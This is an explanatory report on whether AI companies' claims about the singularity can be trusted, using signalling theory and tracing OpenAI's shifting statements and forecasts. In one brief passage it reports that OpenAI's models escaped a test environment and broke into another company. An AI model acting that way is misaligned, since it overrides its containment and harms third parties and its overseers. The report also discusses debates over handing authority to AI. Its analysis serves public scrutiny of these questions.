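# Can AI companies' public statements about the singularity and the AI transition be trusted?

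## What does it mean to trust a company's statement about the future of AI?

In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast interviewer, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026). To decide whether to believe him, a listener has to consider what he means by "the singularity," as well as his honesty, what evidence would count against the claim, and what OpenAI gains if the public accepts it.

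Debates about whether to trust such statements most often concern OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Their leaders predict that AI will soon surpass people at most intellectual work. They also say that everyone will benefit and that they support measures to help society adjust. Outsiders have trouble judging these claims because the companies hold the unreleased models, internal forecasts and test results, and also sell AI, raise money on its prospects and lobby the governments that might regulate it.

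Economists have spent half a century studying this situation, in which an informed speaker has a stake in the listener's decision. Their results show fairly exactly when, and by how much, a statement like Altman's should change a listener's mind, but not whether Altman is right.

### Singularity, superintelligence and the AI transition

In this report, "singularity" means the point at which AI drives its own improvement so fast that the future becomes hard to predict. Companies use the word more loosely. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised it in a 2005 book that predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Kurzweil expected an unmistakable break, while Altman sees a gradual change that begins while people remain in control and daily life still seems normal.

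That difference determines what could prove the claim wrong. If most people still go to work as usual, that is evidence against the claim under Kurzweil's definition but not under Altman's, where each new capability can seem to confirm it. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, rejected the claim using another definition, which requires AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, so he and Altman could agree on every fact about OpenAI's models and still disagree about the singularity.

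Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the most capable humans at nearly all intellectual work. The term refers to a level of ability, whereas the singularity refers to a speed of change. The AI transition is the economic, political and social change that occurs as advanced AI spreads, including job loss and who receives the gains. It does not require superintelligence or a singularity, because much less capable systems could displace many office workers. A company can therefore be wrong about superintelligence and right about the transition, or the reverse.

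### Five kinds of statement

Company leaders make several kinds of statements about the future of AI, often within one speech. The examples in the table are invented, and all of them concern jobs so that only the kind of statement varies.

| Kind of statement | Example | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "AI will do most office work by 2030." | Wait until 2030 and compare |
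| Statement of values | "We want everyone to share in the gains." | Very little |
| Policy proposal | "Congress should tax AI profits to pay for retraining." | See whether the company's lobbyists back such a bill |
| Voluntary commitment | "We will spend $100 million on retraining by 2028." | Check the sum and the date, and complain if the company falls short |
| Legal duty | "Our settlement with the state obliges us to spend that $100 million." | Rely on a court or regulator to enforce it |

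A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company can break without legal penalty. Much of what AI companies promise about safety is voluntary in this sense, including their safety frameworks, which are published rules on which dangerous AI capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. If a statute requires such a document, the same text can gain legal force.

Statements also shift from one kind to another within a sentence. In the same interview, Altman said that superintelligent AI would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". This is phrased as a forecast, but it has no date and no measure of "positive", so it works more like a statement of values. Forecasts from AI companies are also unusual because the companies are building what they forecast. When OpenAI's chief executive predicts superintelligence, he is describing a business plan as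 well as the world, and the prediction may help raise the money that makes it come true.

A company's legal form can also make the distinction between its values and its duties less clear. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, so its statement of purpose has some legal standing. But a duty to weigh a purpose is much looser than a duty to spend $100 million by 2028.

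### Sincere, able, and still willing later

A person who says "I don't trust that company" may mean that its leaders do not believe what they say, that they believe it but cannot bring it about, or that they believe it and could bring it about but will abandon it once it requires too much sacrifice. These are separate complaints, and each calls for different evidence.

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) draw on an older scheme that divides trustworthiness into benevolence, ability and integrity. A developer may show benevolent aims by adopting ethical principles, they write, but it also needs the skills and resources to achieve them, and enough transparency and incentive to follow through. Sincerity is narrower than benevolence, because a company that says it intends to maximise profit, and does intend to, is sincere whether or not its aims are benevolent.

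Arguments about hypocrisy usually pay too little attention to whether a company is able to keep its promises. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists strategic incentives and incompetence as two reasons why others may be unable to count on an actor to do its part. AI companies' largest promises raise a problem closer to incompetence. A company may be completely sincere when it says everyone will share in the wealth from AI, but the distribution of income in a country depends on tax law, wages and who owns shares, which no AI company controls.

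Whether a company will keep a commitment is the hardest part to judge in advance, because the commitment is tested only when it becomes difficult to keep. Two events within days of each other in early 2026 show that a company's general character is a poor guide. Under pressure, Anthropic rewrote a safety pledge so that it promised only to match competitors' efforts, and its chief science officer cited rivals who were "blazing ahead", according to The Next Web. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, after the same leadership had kept a commitment by refusing to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

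Trust in any of these senses comes in degrees. Brundage and colleagues paraphrase the sociologist Diego Gambetta's definition, in which trusting people means thinking it likely enough that they will act helpfully, or at least harmlessly, that you would consider cooperating with them. The probability needed depends on the decision. A one-in-three chance that a forecast is right can be enough for a voter deciding whether to support a retraining programme, but a legislature deciding whether to leave safety to the companies' own promises would want much better odds.

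### When words carry information

Most public statements about the future of AI are cheap talk, a neutral technical term for statements that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether or not they are true. Honest people engage in cheap talk all the time. For example, a stranger's directions to the station are cheap talk, and they are usually good because the stranger has no reason to mislead anyone.

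*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who has a reason to mislead the listener. The speaker knows something the listener does not and sends a message, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. In the textbook version, the truth is a number t, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants an action a that equals t, and loses (a − t)² by missing it. The speaker wants a somewhat higher action, t + b, where b is the speaker's bias, and loses (a − t − b)² by missing it.

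For AI, t might be how close superintelligence is, and a might be how much money and political attention society gives it. A company with a positive b wants society to respond more strongly than the facts justify.

In this setting, honesty can last only if it is vague. If the public took every number at face value, a company that knew the truth to be 0.5 and had a bias of 0.1 would report 0.6. The public would learn to subtract 0.1, and the company would then have a reason to report 0.7. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the speaker in effect reveals only which of a few intervals the truth lies in.

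In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) give the numbers for a bias of 0.1. At most two distinct messages can be credible, one meaning "below 0.3" and the other "above 0.3". The public responds to them with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. A company for which the truth is exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, halfway between these, so it has no preference between the messages. Any company below 0.3 does better with the low message and any company above it with the high one, so no company gains by lying, even though lying carries no penalty. The messages also inform the public, reducing the variance in its picture of the truth to 37% of what it was before anyone spoke.

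The same reasoning shows how much bias makes the company's statements uninformative. A company at the dividing point, c, must be indifferent between the two messages, so its preferred response, c + b, must lie halfway between c/2 and (1 + c)/2, the midpoints of the two intervals. Solving for c gives c = 1/2 − 2b. The dividing point therefore falls as the bias grows, and it reaches zero when b = 1/4. The low category is then empty, so every company sends the same message whatever it knows and the listener learns nothing, which economists call babbling.

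Nobody has measured b for OpenAI or any other AI company, and the figure of 1/4 depends on this model's assumptions. It is also a large bias, equal to a quarter of the range of possible truths. Blume and colleagues show that even when the bias is larger, some information can get through a channel that sometimes garbles messages, though none would get through a perfect one. But Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory, points out that babbling is always a possible outcome, because a speaker has no reason to choose words carefully for an audience that ignores them. Wolitzky also describes a case where babbling is the only possible outcome, because the speaker wants the listener to say yes whatever the truth is. A company that only wants to close an investment round is close to that position when it addresses investors.

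The model has two less familiar consequences that matter more than the threshold for reading company statements. The first is that modest claims are more precise than grand ones. When the speaker's bias is upward, each interval is wider than the one below it by 4b (in the example, the widths are 0.7 and 0.3), so the highest message covers the widest range and is the least informative. If a speaker wants to seem close to a breakthrough, an admission of being far from one deserves more belief than an announcement that it has arrived.

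To use that rule, though, a reader has to know which way the speaker is biased, and an AI company's bias changes with its audience. Investors and recruits reward a company for seeming powerful, while regulators may punish it for seeming dangerous. A warning that a new model could help criminals works against the company's interest when legislators hear it, but in a sales meeting it may help the company sell the model by making it seem powerful.

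The other consequence is that a speaker's comparisons can be credible even when its overall enthusiasm is not. Wolitzky describes an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants the customer to buy either one. Praising both would convey no information, but the seller can credibly say which is better because it has no stake in which one the customer chooses. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. An AI company has an obvious stake in the claim that AI will transform the economy, but much less of a stake in whether people expect AI to transform accounting before nursing, so its ranking of occupations may be worth hearing.

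### When actions carry information

When a speaker's statements alone are not enough to judge by, a listener can look at what the speaker has spent or given up. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer could identify able applicants when every applicant claims to be able. In his numerical example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and the rest are worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart. Education does not make any of them more productive, but it costs the more able workers half as much: y units of education cost them y/2 and cost the others y.

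Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of schooling and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement earns a worker an extra 1. Each unit of schooling costs less able workers 1 and able workers half as much. Less able workers won't meet a requirement above 1 unit, because the schooling would cost them more than they gain. Able workers will meet it as long as it is below 2 units. If the requirement is between 1 and 2, only able workers will choose to get the diploma, so the employer can use it to identify them, which it could not do from workers' claims alone.

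The same condition applies to companies. A costly signal is an action that costs a sincere actor less than the benefit of being believed, but costs an insincere actor more than that benefit. Suppose public belief in a company's good intentions is worth 100 units to it, and some action costs a sincere company 60 and an insincere one 150. The sincere company would gain a net 40 by acting and the insincere one would lose 50, so only the sincere company acts.

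A costly action is evidence of sincerity only if it costs an insincere company more than a sincere one. If the action cost both companies 60, both would take it and the public would learn nothing. Usually the insincere company's cost is higher because the action blocks something it was planning to do. For example, a ban on selling to a certain kind of customer costs little to a company that never meant to sell to them.

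A signal can also become less informative over time. If the benefit of being believed rises from 100 to 200 while the costs stay the same, both companies now find the action worthwhile, and it no longer distinguishes them. An act of restraint or generosity that revealed something about a small research laboratory may reveal nothing about it once its valuation and its need for political favour have grown many times over.

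Companies' environmental pledges offer a longer record of the same problem. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) applies Spence's model and Crawford and Sobel's model to them. Publishing a net-zero pledge or joining a sustainability index costs almost nothing, whether or not the firm follows through. Refitting a factory is expensive and visible, and a communications department cannot do it. AI companies have few comparable ways to prove their sincerity, because much of what they might do happens inside computers and meeting rooms that outsiders never see.

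In a 2023 brief on signals in AI policy, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sorted the costs of signals by when the sender pays them. A government or company ties its hands when it makes a commitment to an audience that will punish it for backing down. Sunk costs, such as money spent on testing facilities, come at the start. Instalment costs, such as continuing verification of AI systems, come later and continue. Reducible costs, such as investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret, also come at the start, but the sender can earn them back. These are weak evidence of sincerity, because customers may want interpretable models anyway and an insincere company would build them too. Tying hands works only if the audience remembers the promise and can punish the company.

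CSET also warns that companies may see costs differently from governments, which makes real cases hard to interpret. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a report on a new model's tests and safeguards, for a model it had decided not to release to the public. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* attributes the decision to the model's skill at cyberattack and notes that selected technology partners still received access. Forgone sales are a cost, but their strength as a signal depends on how much holding back would have cost a company that did not care about the danger. Such a company might have done much the same if it had been short of computing capacity or had valued the publicity.

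Political spending can also be evidence of a company's position. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. A company might call for regulation in speeches, which costs it nothing, while spending money on a super PAC that opposes regulation.

### Why a sincere plan may not last

Spence's condition helps to detect insincerity when a company makes a statement, but it doesn't protect against a sincere company later changing course. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that this can happen without dishonesty, short-sightedness or any change in what the planner wants. It happens because the best plan today includes actions that will no longer be best when the time comes to take them, a problem called time inconsistency.

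One of their examples is a flood plain. A government doesn't want anyone to build houses there, so it sincerely announces that it will not pay for dams and levees. People would build elsewhere if they believed this, but they can see that a government that cares about its citizens will protect them once the houses are built. So they ignore the announcement and build on the flood plain, and the government then pays for the dams and levees.

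The other example, patents, is closer to a company's promise. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage them to invent. Once an invention exists, the public would be better off if everyone could copy it immediately, so a government that always did what was best from then on would cancel the patent.

An AI company could end up in the same position as the government. Suppose it promises to stop development if its models show some dangerous ability. Safety-minded researchers join, regulators hold off, and customers feel reassured. Two years later the ability appears. By then the company has already benefited from the promise, and keeping it would hand the market to competitors. Its leaders may care about safety as much as they did at the start, and may sincerely believe that the world is safer with them in the lead than with a rival there. If they carry on for that reason,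 an outsider who correctly judged them sincere at the start would still have been wrong to expect them to stop.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, raised a similar but more practical worry in a report. It judged that AI laboratories' voluntary arrangements for sharing information with the US government would probably prove insufficient as the disadvantages of transparency grow (CNAS, 2025).

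Kydland and Prescott's remedy was to replace case-by-case judgement with rules. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes a rule that prescribes the same course in all circumstances, such as never providing flood relief, from one that fixes in advance how the response will vary with circumstances. An AI company could likewise promise to pause unconditionally, or to pause only if its competitors do. The conditional promise is easier to keep and protects the public less, but it is still a rule if the company writes down the condition beforehand. If the company adds a condition later, when it wants to be released from the promise, it is exercising discretion.

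Rules need something that makes them hard to break. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which concerns how the United States might reassure rival states about its use of advanced AI, distinguishes costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", which are steps that make breaking a promise difficult or impossible. For a company, a foreclosure guarantee might be a contract that a third party can enforce, or a transfer of decisions to a body the chief executive cannot dismiss. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use", because it also supports extortion and brinkmanship and can leave no recourse when something goes wrong. A company can also reasonably object to promises it can never revise, since AI changes from month to month. If it keeps the right to revise a promise, it should do so on set terms, such as giving public notice and reasons.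 Without such terms, the promise never bound the company to anything.

### Claims that outsiders can check

The reasoning so far assumes that the listener has to guess, but it is often possible to check. Brundage and colleagues wrote their report to help people do that. It is of interest here because several of its 59 authors, including the lead author, worked at OpenAI at the time. They argued that ethics principles are not binding and that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a developer's actions match them. People who board aeroplanes trust the technologies, laws and institutions that surround the manufacturer, rather than its publicity about safety.

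"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be judged using evidence and arguments. Assessing the companies' record requires a slightly stricter definition, in which a verifiable claim is a statement that outsiders can check against evidence the speaker does not control. For example, anyone can check that a company published a system card and when. But if the company designed the tests, ran them and chose which to include, a reader must take its word that the model scored as the card reports.

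Brundage and colleagues list sample promises that an AI developer might make, which vary widely in how easily they can be checked. An auditor with access could determine whether a company had kept a promise to follow the data usage protocols it specified. If a company promises to assess and report any harmful social effects of its systems, an outsider can check that the reports exist but can't easily tell whether they are complete. No auditor could verify a promise to act "in a way that aligns with society's interests".

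One recommendation is to break a broad claim down, as engineers do for nuclear plants and aircraft. The company states the top claim, such as "this system is safe enough to release", and divides it into narrower claims. For each one, it gives evidence and an argument linking that evidence to the claim. Critics can then attack a particular link. The method quickly exposes empty claims, because nobody can say what the narrower claims would be.

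Being able to check a statement changes the speaker's incentives as well as what the listener knows. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the speaker can say anything. In other models, the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie, because the listener can verify what they say. Withholding information then looks suspicious, so if a company publishes its results on only nine of the ten standard tests, a reasonable reader assumes that the tenth went badly. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies the intermediate case, in which the speaker can lie but faces consequences for it. Most corporate speech fits this case. A false statement to investors can bring a lawsuit, and a false boast on a podcast usually brings an awkward news story.

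Brundage and colleagues, who advocate verifying AI developers' claims, concede that not all important claims can be verified. The statements that matter most to the public, that superintelligence is near and that it will benefit everyone, are among those that cannot be. An audit of OpenAI in 2026 cannot establish whether its products will turn out to be good for humanity. Outsiders can check smaller related claims about what the company spent, which bills it supported, and whether it published what it said it would.

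### A worked example

We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, to calculate how differently words and actions that require a sacrifice count as evidence. The percentages below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose 100 out of 200 AI companies sincerely intend to share the gains from AI. A reader who knows nothing else about one of the 200 should put the chance that it is sincere at 50%. The company then announces that it wants AI to benefit everyone. Suppose 95 of the sincere companies would say this, and 85 of the insincere ones would too, because it is easy to say and popular. Of the 180 companies that would say it, 95 are sincere, so the reader's estimate rises from 50% to about 53%.

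Suppose instead that the company takes an expensive step, such as irrevocably placing a large block of its shares in a fund. Perhaps 60 of the sincere companies and 10 of the insincere ones would do this. Of the 70 companies that act, 60 are sincere, so the estimated probability that the company is sincere rises to 86%.

| Evidence | Sincere companies that would produce it | Insincere companies that would produce it | Estimate, starting from 50% |
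|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the statement | 95 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 53% |
| Takes the costly step | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 86% |
| Does not take the costly step | 40 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 31% |

How far the estimate moves depends on the ratio between the two groups. Of every 100 companies in each group, 95 sincere and 85 insincere ones make the statement, a ratio of about 1.1, so the statement is nearly worthless as evidence. The costly step is strong evidence because 60 sincere companies take it and only 10 insincere ones do, a ratio of 6. Not taking the step lowers the estimate only to 31%, because 40 of the 100 sincere companies don't take it either. A company may have good reasons for not giving away its shares.

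The same ratios move a sceptic from 20% to 22% on hearing the statement, and from 20% to 60% on seeing the step. Repeating the statement adds little evidence, because a company that has said once that it wants to benefit everyone will keep saying so whether it means it or not. The weak point of the calculation is the assumption that only 10 in 100 insincere companies would take the step. If 30 would, because it brings tax relief or good press, a reader who began at 50% reaches only 67%. Most real disputes about a company's gestures are about that figure, and outsiders seldom have a good way to settle it.

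The arithmetic also assumes that a company is either sincere or not, which is its largest simplification. A safety team may fully intend to honour a commitment it writes, while the people who set release dates regard it as advice. Leaders also leave, and their successors can inherit promises they don't believe in. Kydland and Prescott observed that a change of administration immediately changes what people expect of policy, and the departure of a founder or head of safety can reasonably change what people expect of a company. Even a sincere statement can be wrong, so a reader who is 86% sure that Altman believes what he says about the singularity still has little evidence that it is true.

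But a speaker with a reputation to protect can lose something by making false statements. *The Confidence Game* (2026) summarises earlier work by Sobel in which a speaker who will face the same listener again may be more honest in order to build credibility. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists track records and repeated dealings among the things that can make cheap talk credible. Spence argued in 1973 that job seekers need costly signals because they enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for reliability, while more prominent actors have a reputation to protect. The chief executive of a large AI company, who speaks in public every week, is among the most prominent actors.

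A reputation for honesty suffers only when listeners can compare a statement with what happened later. They can do this with a dated forecast or a sum of money, but not with a phrase like "hugely positive". People also protect their reputation so that others will believe them in the future. A leader who really expects the world to become unrecognisable within a few years has less reason than most to protect a good name for the years after that.

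## How do companies describe the singularity, and how has the message changed?

Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI described the approach of superintelligence as an existential danger, then as a gentle change, and then as "awesome for the world". Finally, it said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. The technology also changed a lot over this period, so the changes in message were not necessarily dishonest. But OpenAI gave little new evidence for some of the new descriptions, and several gave outsiders less to check than the previous one.

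### OpenAI's statements in order

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI said it wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", to arrive gradually so that people and governments would have time to adapt. It did not promise this, and wrote that major changes might come "surprisingly quickly" once AI could accelerate its own progress. It expected the final stages to be fast even if the start was slow. OpenAI said it would be delighted if the people in the field who thought the risks were fictitious were right, but it would "operate as if these risks are existential". It also conceded that its progress could stall and that developers might have to slow down together at critical moments.

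In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI signed the Statement on AI Risk, which reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The other signatories included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and more than 100 professors of AI. The statement gives no date or probability, so people who put the risk of extinction at 1% and at 50% could both sign it.

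Two years later the tone was very different. In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his personal blog, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can turn back, and takeoff is the period in which AI rapidly outgrows human ability. He called the use of AI tools in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI still. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expected the world to grow rich so quickly that it could consider policies it had never been able to afford. He wrote that living through these changes would feel "impressive but manageable".

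In 2023, OpenAI hoped the transition would be gradual. In a later essay, Altman wrote that this is how the singularity happens, "bit by bit". He gave no reason to think that the fast final stages OpenAI had expected would not come. In the same essay, he imagined AI doing a decade's worth of research in a month, which is hard to reconcile with a slow change.

OpenAI published its next major statement, *AI progress and recommendations*, in November 2025. It judged its systems to be closer to 80% than 20% of the way to an AI researcher, and still expected daily life to feel "surprisingly constant". It called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down to study them. It also described two schools of thought, one holding that AI is like earlier technologies and ordinary policy will be enough, and the other that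 superintelligence will spread at a speed humanity has never seen. OpenAI applied the first view to AI about as capable as the systems of the time, for which it wanted very little new regulation, but gave no test for when the second would start to apply.

By April 2026, the main theme had become who would hold power. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that a handful of companies could control superintelligence or people could hold that power in a decentralised way, and that OpenAI favoured the latter. He attributed the company's enormous purchases of computing capacity, made while its revenue was relatively small, to a "fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity". The last of the five principles, adaptability, reserves OpenAI's right to change its positions. Altman also promised to be open about when, how and why its operating principles change, and outsiders can hold him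 to that promise more easily than to anything else in the post. Neither this post nor *The Gentle Singularity* contains the word "existential" or "extinction".

In a July 2026 podcast, Altman said that we are "in the singularity". The podcast appeared days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took him to mean that AI can now improve itself. Altman also called some of the visions other companies were offering "quite terrifying" and said he would make sure someone pushed back against them. The three company posts described above don't contain the word "singularity", though Altman uses it freely on his blog and in interviews.

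The celebratory tone did not last. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. They presented human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not say where the first limit should be or who would check it.

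### From a break to a slope

The idea of a singularity is older than the AI companies. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann. A colleague recalled in 1958 that von Neumann had spoken of accelerating progress that would one day let machines improve their own design. Kurzweil's later version has an unmistakable break, as the previous section described, while Altman's does not.

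Without a break, the singularity no longer has a date. Suppose some measure of AI's ability doubles every year. In any year, people see twice as much ability a year ahead and half as much a year behind, so no year stands out. This is the curve Altman describes, which "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Now suppose each doubling takes half as long as the last, going from a year to six months to three months and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2, so unlimited doublings fit into two years. This curve grows without limit as it approaches the two-year mark, and mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Real progress would run into physical limits first, but anyone could still check whether the doublings were speeding up.

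Someone who says that we are in a singularity of the second kind is making a prediction. On the first kind of curve, "we are in the singularity" is as true in 2026 as it was in 2020 or 1990, and steady progress of any sort will seem to confirm it. Altman could make his statement checkable by naming a measure and saying how quickly its rate of improvement is rising. OpenAI favours one candidate, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. Constantin reports that Pachocki published the company's scores in November 2026. They come from OpenAI's own models and tests, but a published series of scores is much easier to dispute than a general impression of progress.

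People in the industry also use the two senses side by side. Almost four months after Altman said the singularity had arrived, *Handing over humanity*, by the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), described San Francisco as on the eve of the singularity. In many of her circles, people thought recursive self-improvement was perhaps a few months away.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the gradual picture is wrong, and says so in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a long reply to Altman's essay. Altman had found the world less strange than one might expect so close to superintelligence. Mowshowitz answered that building something can make the world look weird, but being close to building it does not. On this view, the world would look calm just before either a gentle or a violent singularity, so the present calm isn't evidence for a gentle one.

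Mowshowitz made a similar point about Altman's reassurance that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. People did those things in 1000 BCE, and he wrote that, as a forecast, the statement amounts to saying that people will be alive.

### What the other companies say, and who should decide

Anthropic's economists write more cautiously about speed than Altman does. In *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues say AI that builds its own successors is a possibility that could accelerate progress, but that nobody knows how quickly or how far. Some of their colleagues have been much blunter about danger. Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) reports that in September 2026 several Anthropic employees wrote online that AI of the kind they are building could kill billions of people within a few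 years.

Elon Musk, who founded xAI, uses "singularity" as loosely as Altman does. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in July, in reply to a post about recent advances that included the Hugging Face incident. Musk has said for more than a decade that people will be "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives.

Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote on 22 November that superintelligence was arriving and that what humanity does in the next year will matter greatly. He was responding to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unsolved for more than 150 years. *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Wang called building the atomic bomb "a homework problem" by comparison. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella,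 2026) reports that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI a thousand times smarter than they are. He wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

An argument about that handover was already under way. In August Altman told the podcaster David Senra that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future", and TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* connects the remark with his rival Amodei. In October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard about what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, as quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).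 OpenAI then put the lecture on its website as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own and not necessarily the company's. The essay is a fair sign of what OpenAI is willing to publish, but it doesn't commit the company to Ball's views.

The rivals did not name Anthropic, but *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that they had it in mind. The article quotes Amodei as saying in February 2026 that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical and safety-critical cases. It also reports that in 2024 he suggested that AI systems might one day lead research groups and give people orders, and that in one possible future economy they might distribute resources based on what they thought it made sense to reward in humans. An Anthropic slide from several years earlier, which came out in litigation, described a "utopia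 ruled by god in a box". People familiar with internal discussions told Mills that some employees expect humanity to hand over authority safely, and think that in many cases it should.

Anthropic replied that Amodei has often argued publicly for human control of AI, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge, even if they make worse decisions than a machine would.

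Much of this dispute is about the difference between delegating a task and giving up authority. A hospital that lets AI read its scans is delegating, because it can take the work back. Most of Amodei's examples are of this kind. So is an argument often made by people who share his view, that people should drive less if self-driving cars are demonstrably safer. Neither Wang nor Altman has objected to this kind of delegation. An economy in which AI decides what to reward is closer to giving up authority, though Amodei offered it as one possibility and said the distribution could derive from human values. Anthropic replies that it trains Claude to respect oversight. That helps to stop AI from taking control, but it does less to address the critics' fear that people will hand control over willingly.

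The critics also have an interest here, because Anthropic leads the field and, according to Mills, some AI executives worry in private that talk of turning decisions over to AI is feeding a political backlash against the whole industry. The critics' own conduct is open to the same complaint. *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem* (O'Shei, 2026) is a reply to an Altman post on X. O'Shei argues that developers who refuse AI coding tools already risk losing their jobs to colleagues who use them, and that Altman praises human agency while OpenAI encourages people to use its products as much as possible. Altman may be sincere, but a general statement in favour of human control rules out few company practices.

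### How the dated forecasts turned out

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights", and that robots able to do real-world tasks "may" arrive in 2027.

Altman's first prediction, that AI would produce novel insights, came true by any reasonable meaning of the phrase. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Alpoge said he guided the AI through the proof until it "began to leave me in awe". His guidance matters when judging whether AI can do mathematics alone, but Altman had not predicted that it would.

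Altman's robot forecast is not due until the end of 2027, but it is hard to see how it could fail. The word "may" allows for either outcome, and self-driving cars, which are robots that do a task in the real world, were already carrying passengers through city streets when he wrote. A more specific forecast, such as a household robot that can cook and clean in a home it has never seen, would have been worth scoring.

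OpenAI's more modest forecasts were less accurate. In a November 2025 post, the company said it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The Riemann hypothesis was resolved about a year after the post.

| Forecast | Made | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with novel insights, likely in 2026 | Altman, June 2025 | Correct |
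| Robots doing real-world tasks, perhaps in 2027 | Altman, June 2025 | Not due, and too vague to fail |
| A fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 | OpenAI, autumn 2025 | Softened in June 2026 |
| "Very small discoveries" in 2026 | OpenAI, November 2025 | Much too low |
| More significant discoveries in 2028 and beyond | OpenAI, November 2025 | More than a year early |

Altman and Pachocki later softened the forecast, writing that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction of our research" done by AI working with its researchers, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. They presented the change as a choice about what kind of society people want. It could equally be a technical retreat, and The Decoder left the question open. A company that replaces a target with a weaker one before the deadline avoids a visible miss,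 so anyone tracking its forecasts should keep the original wording.

Five forecasts, several of them vague, are too few to establish anyone's reliability. But they do count against the claim that AI companies always exaggerate, because OpenAI's most clearly wrong forecast was too modest.

Altman also wrote in his essay that scientists already tell OpenAI they are "two or three times more productive" than before AI. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether their wages should therefore have doubled or tripled too. Mowshowitz put the objection to an OpenAI model and got the answer that pay follows bargaining power and trails output by years. The larger problem is that becoming faster at some tasks raises overall productivity by less. Someone who becomes four times as fast at half of their job still needs 62.5% of the time they used to, which makes them 1.6 times as productive. To double their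 output, they would have to become four times as fast at two-thirds of the job. Some scientists may well have done so, but the productivity gains Altman cites are self-reported rather than measured.

### Hype, false comfort or belief

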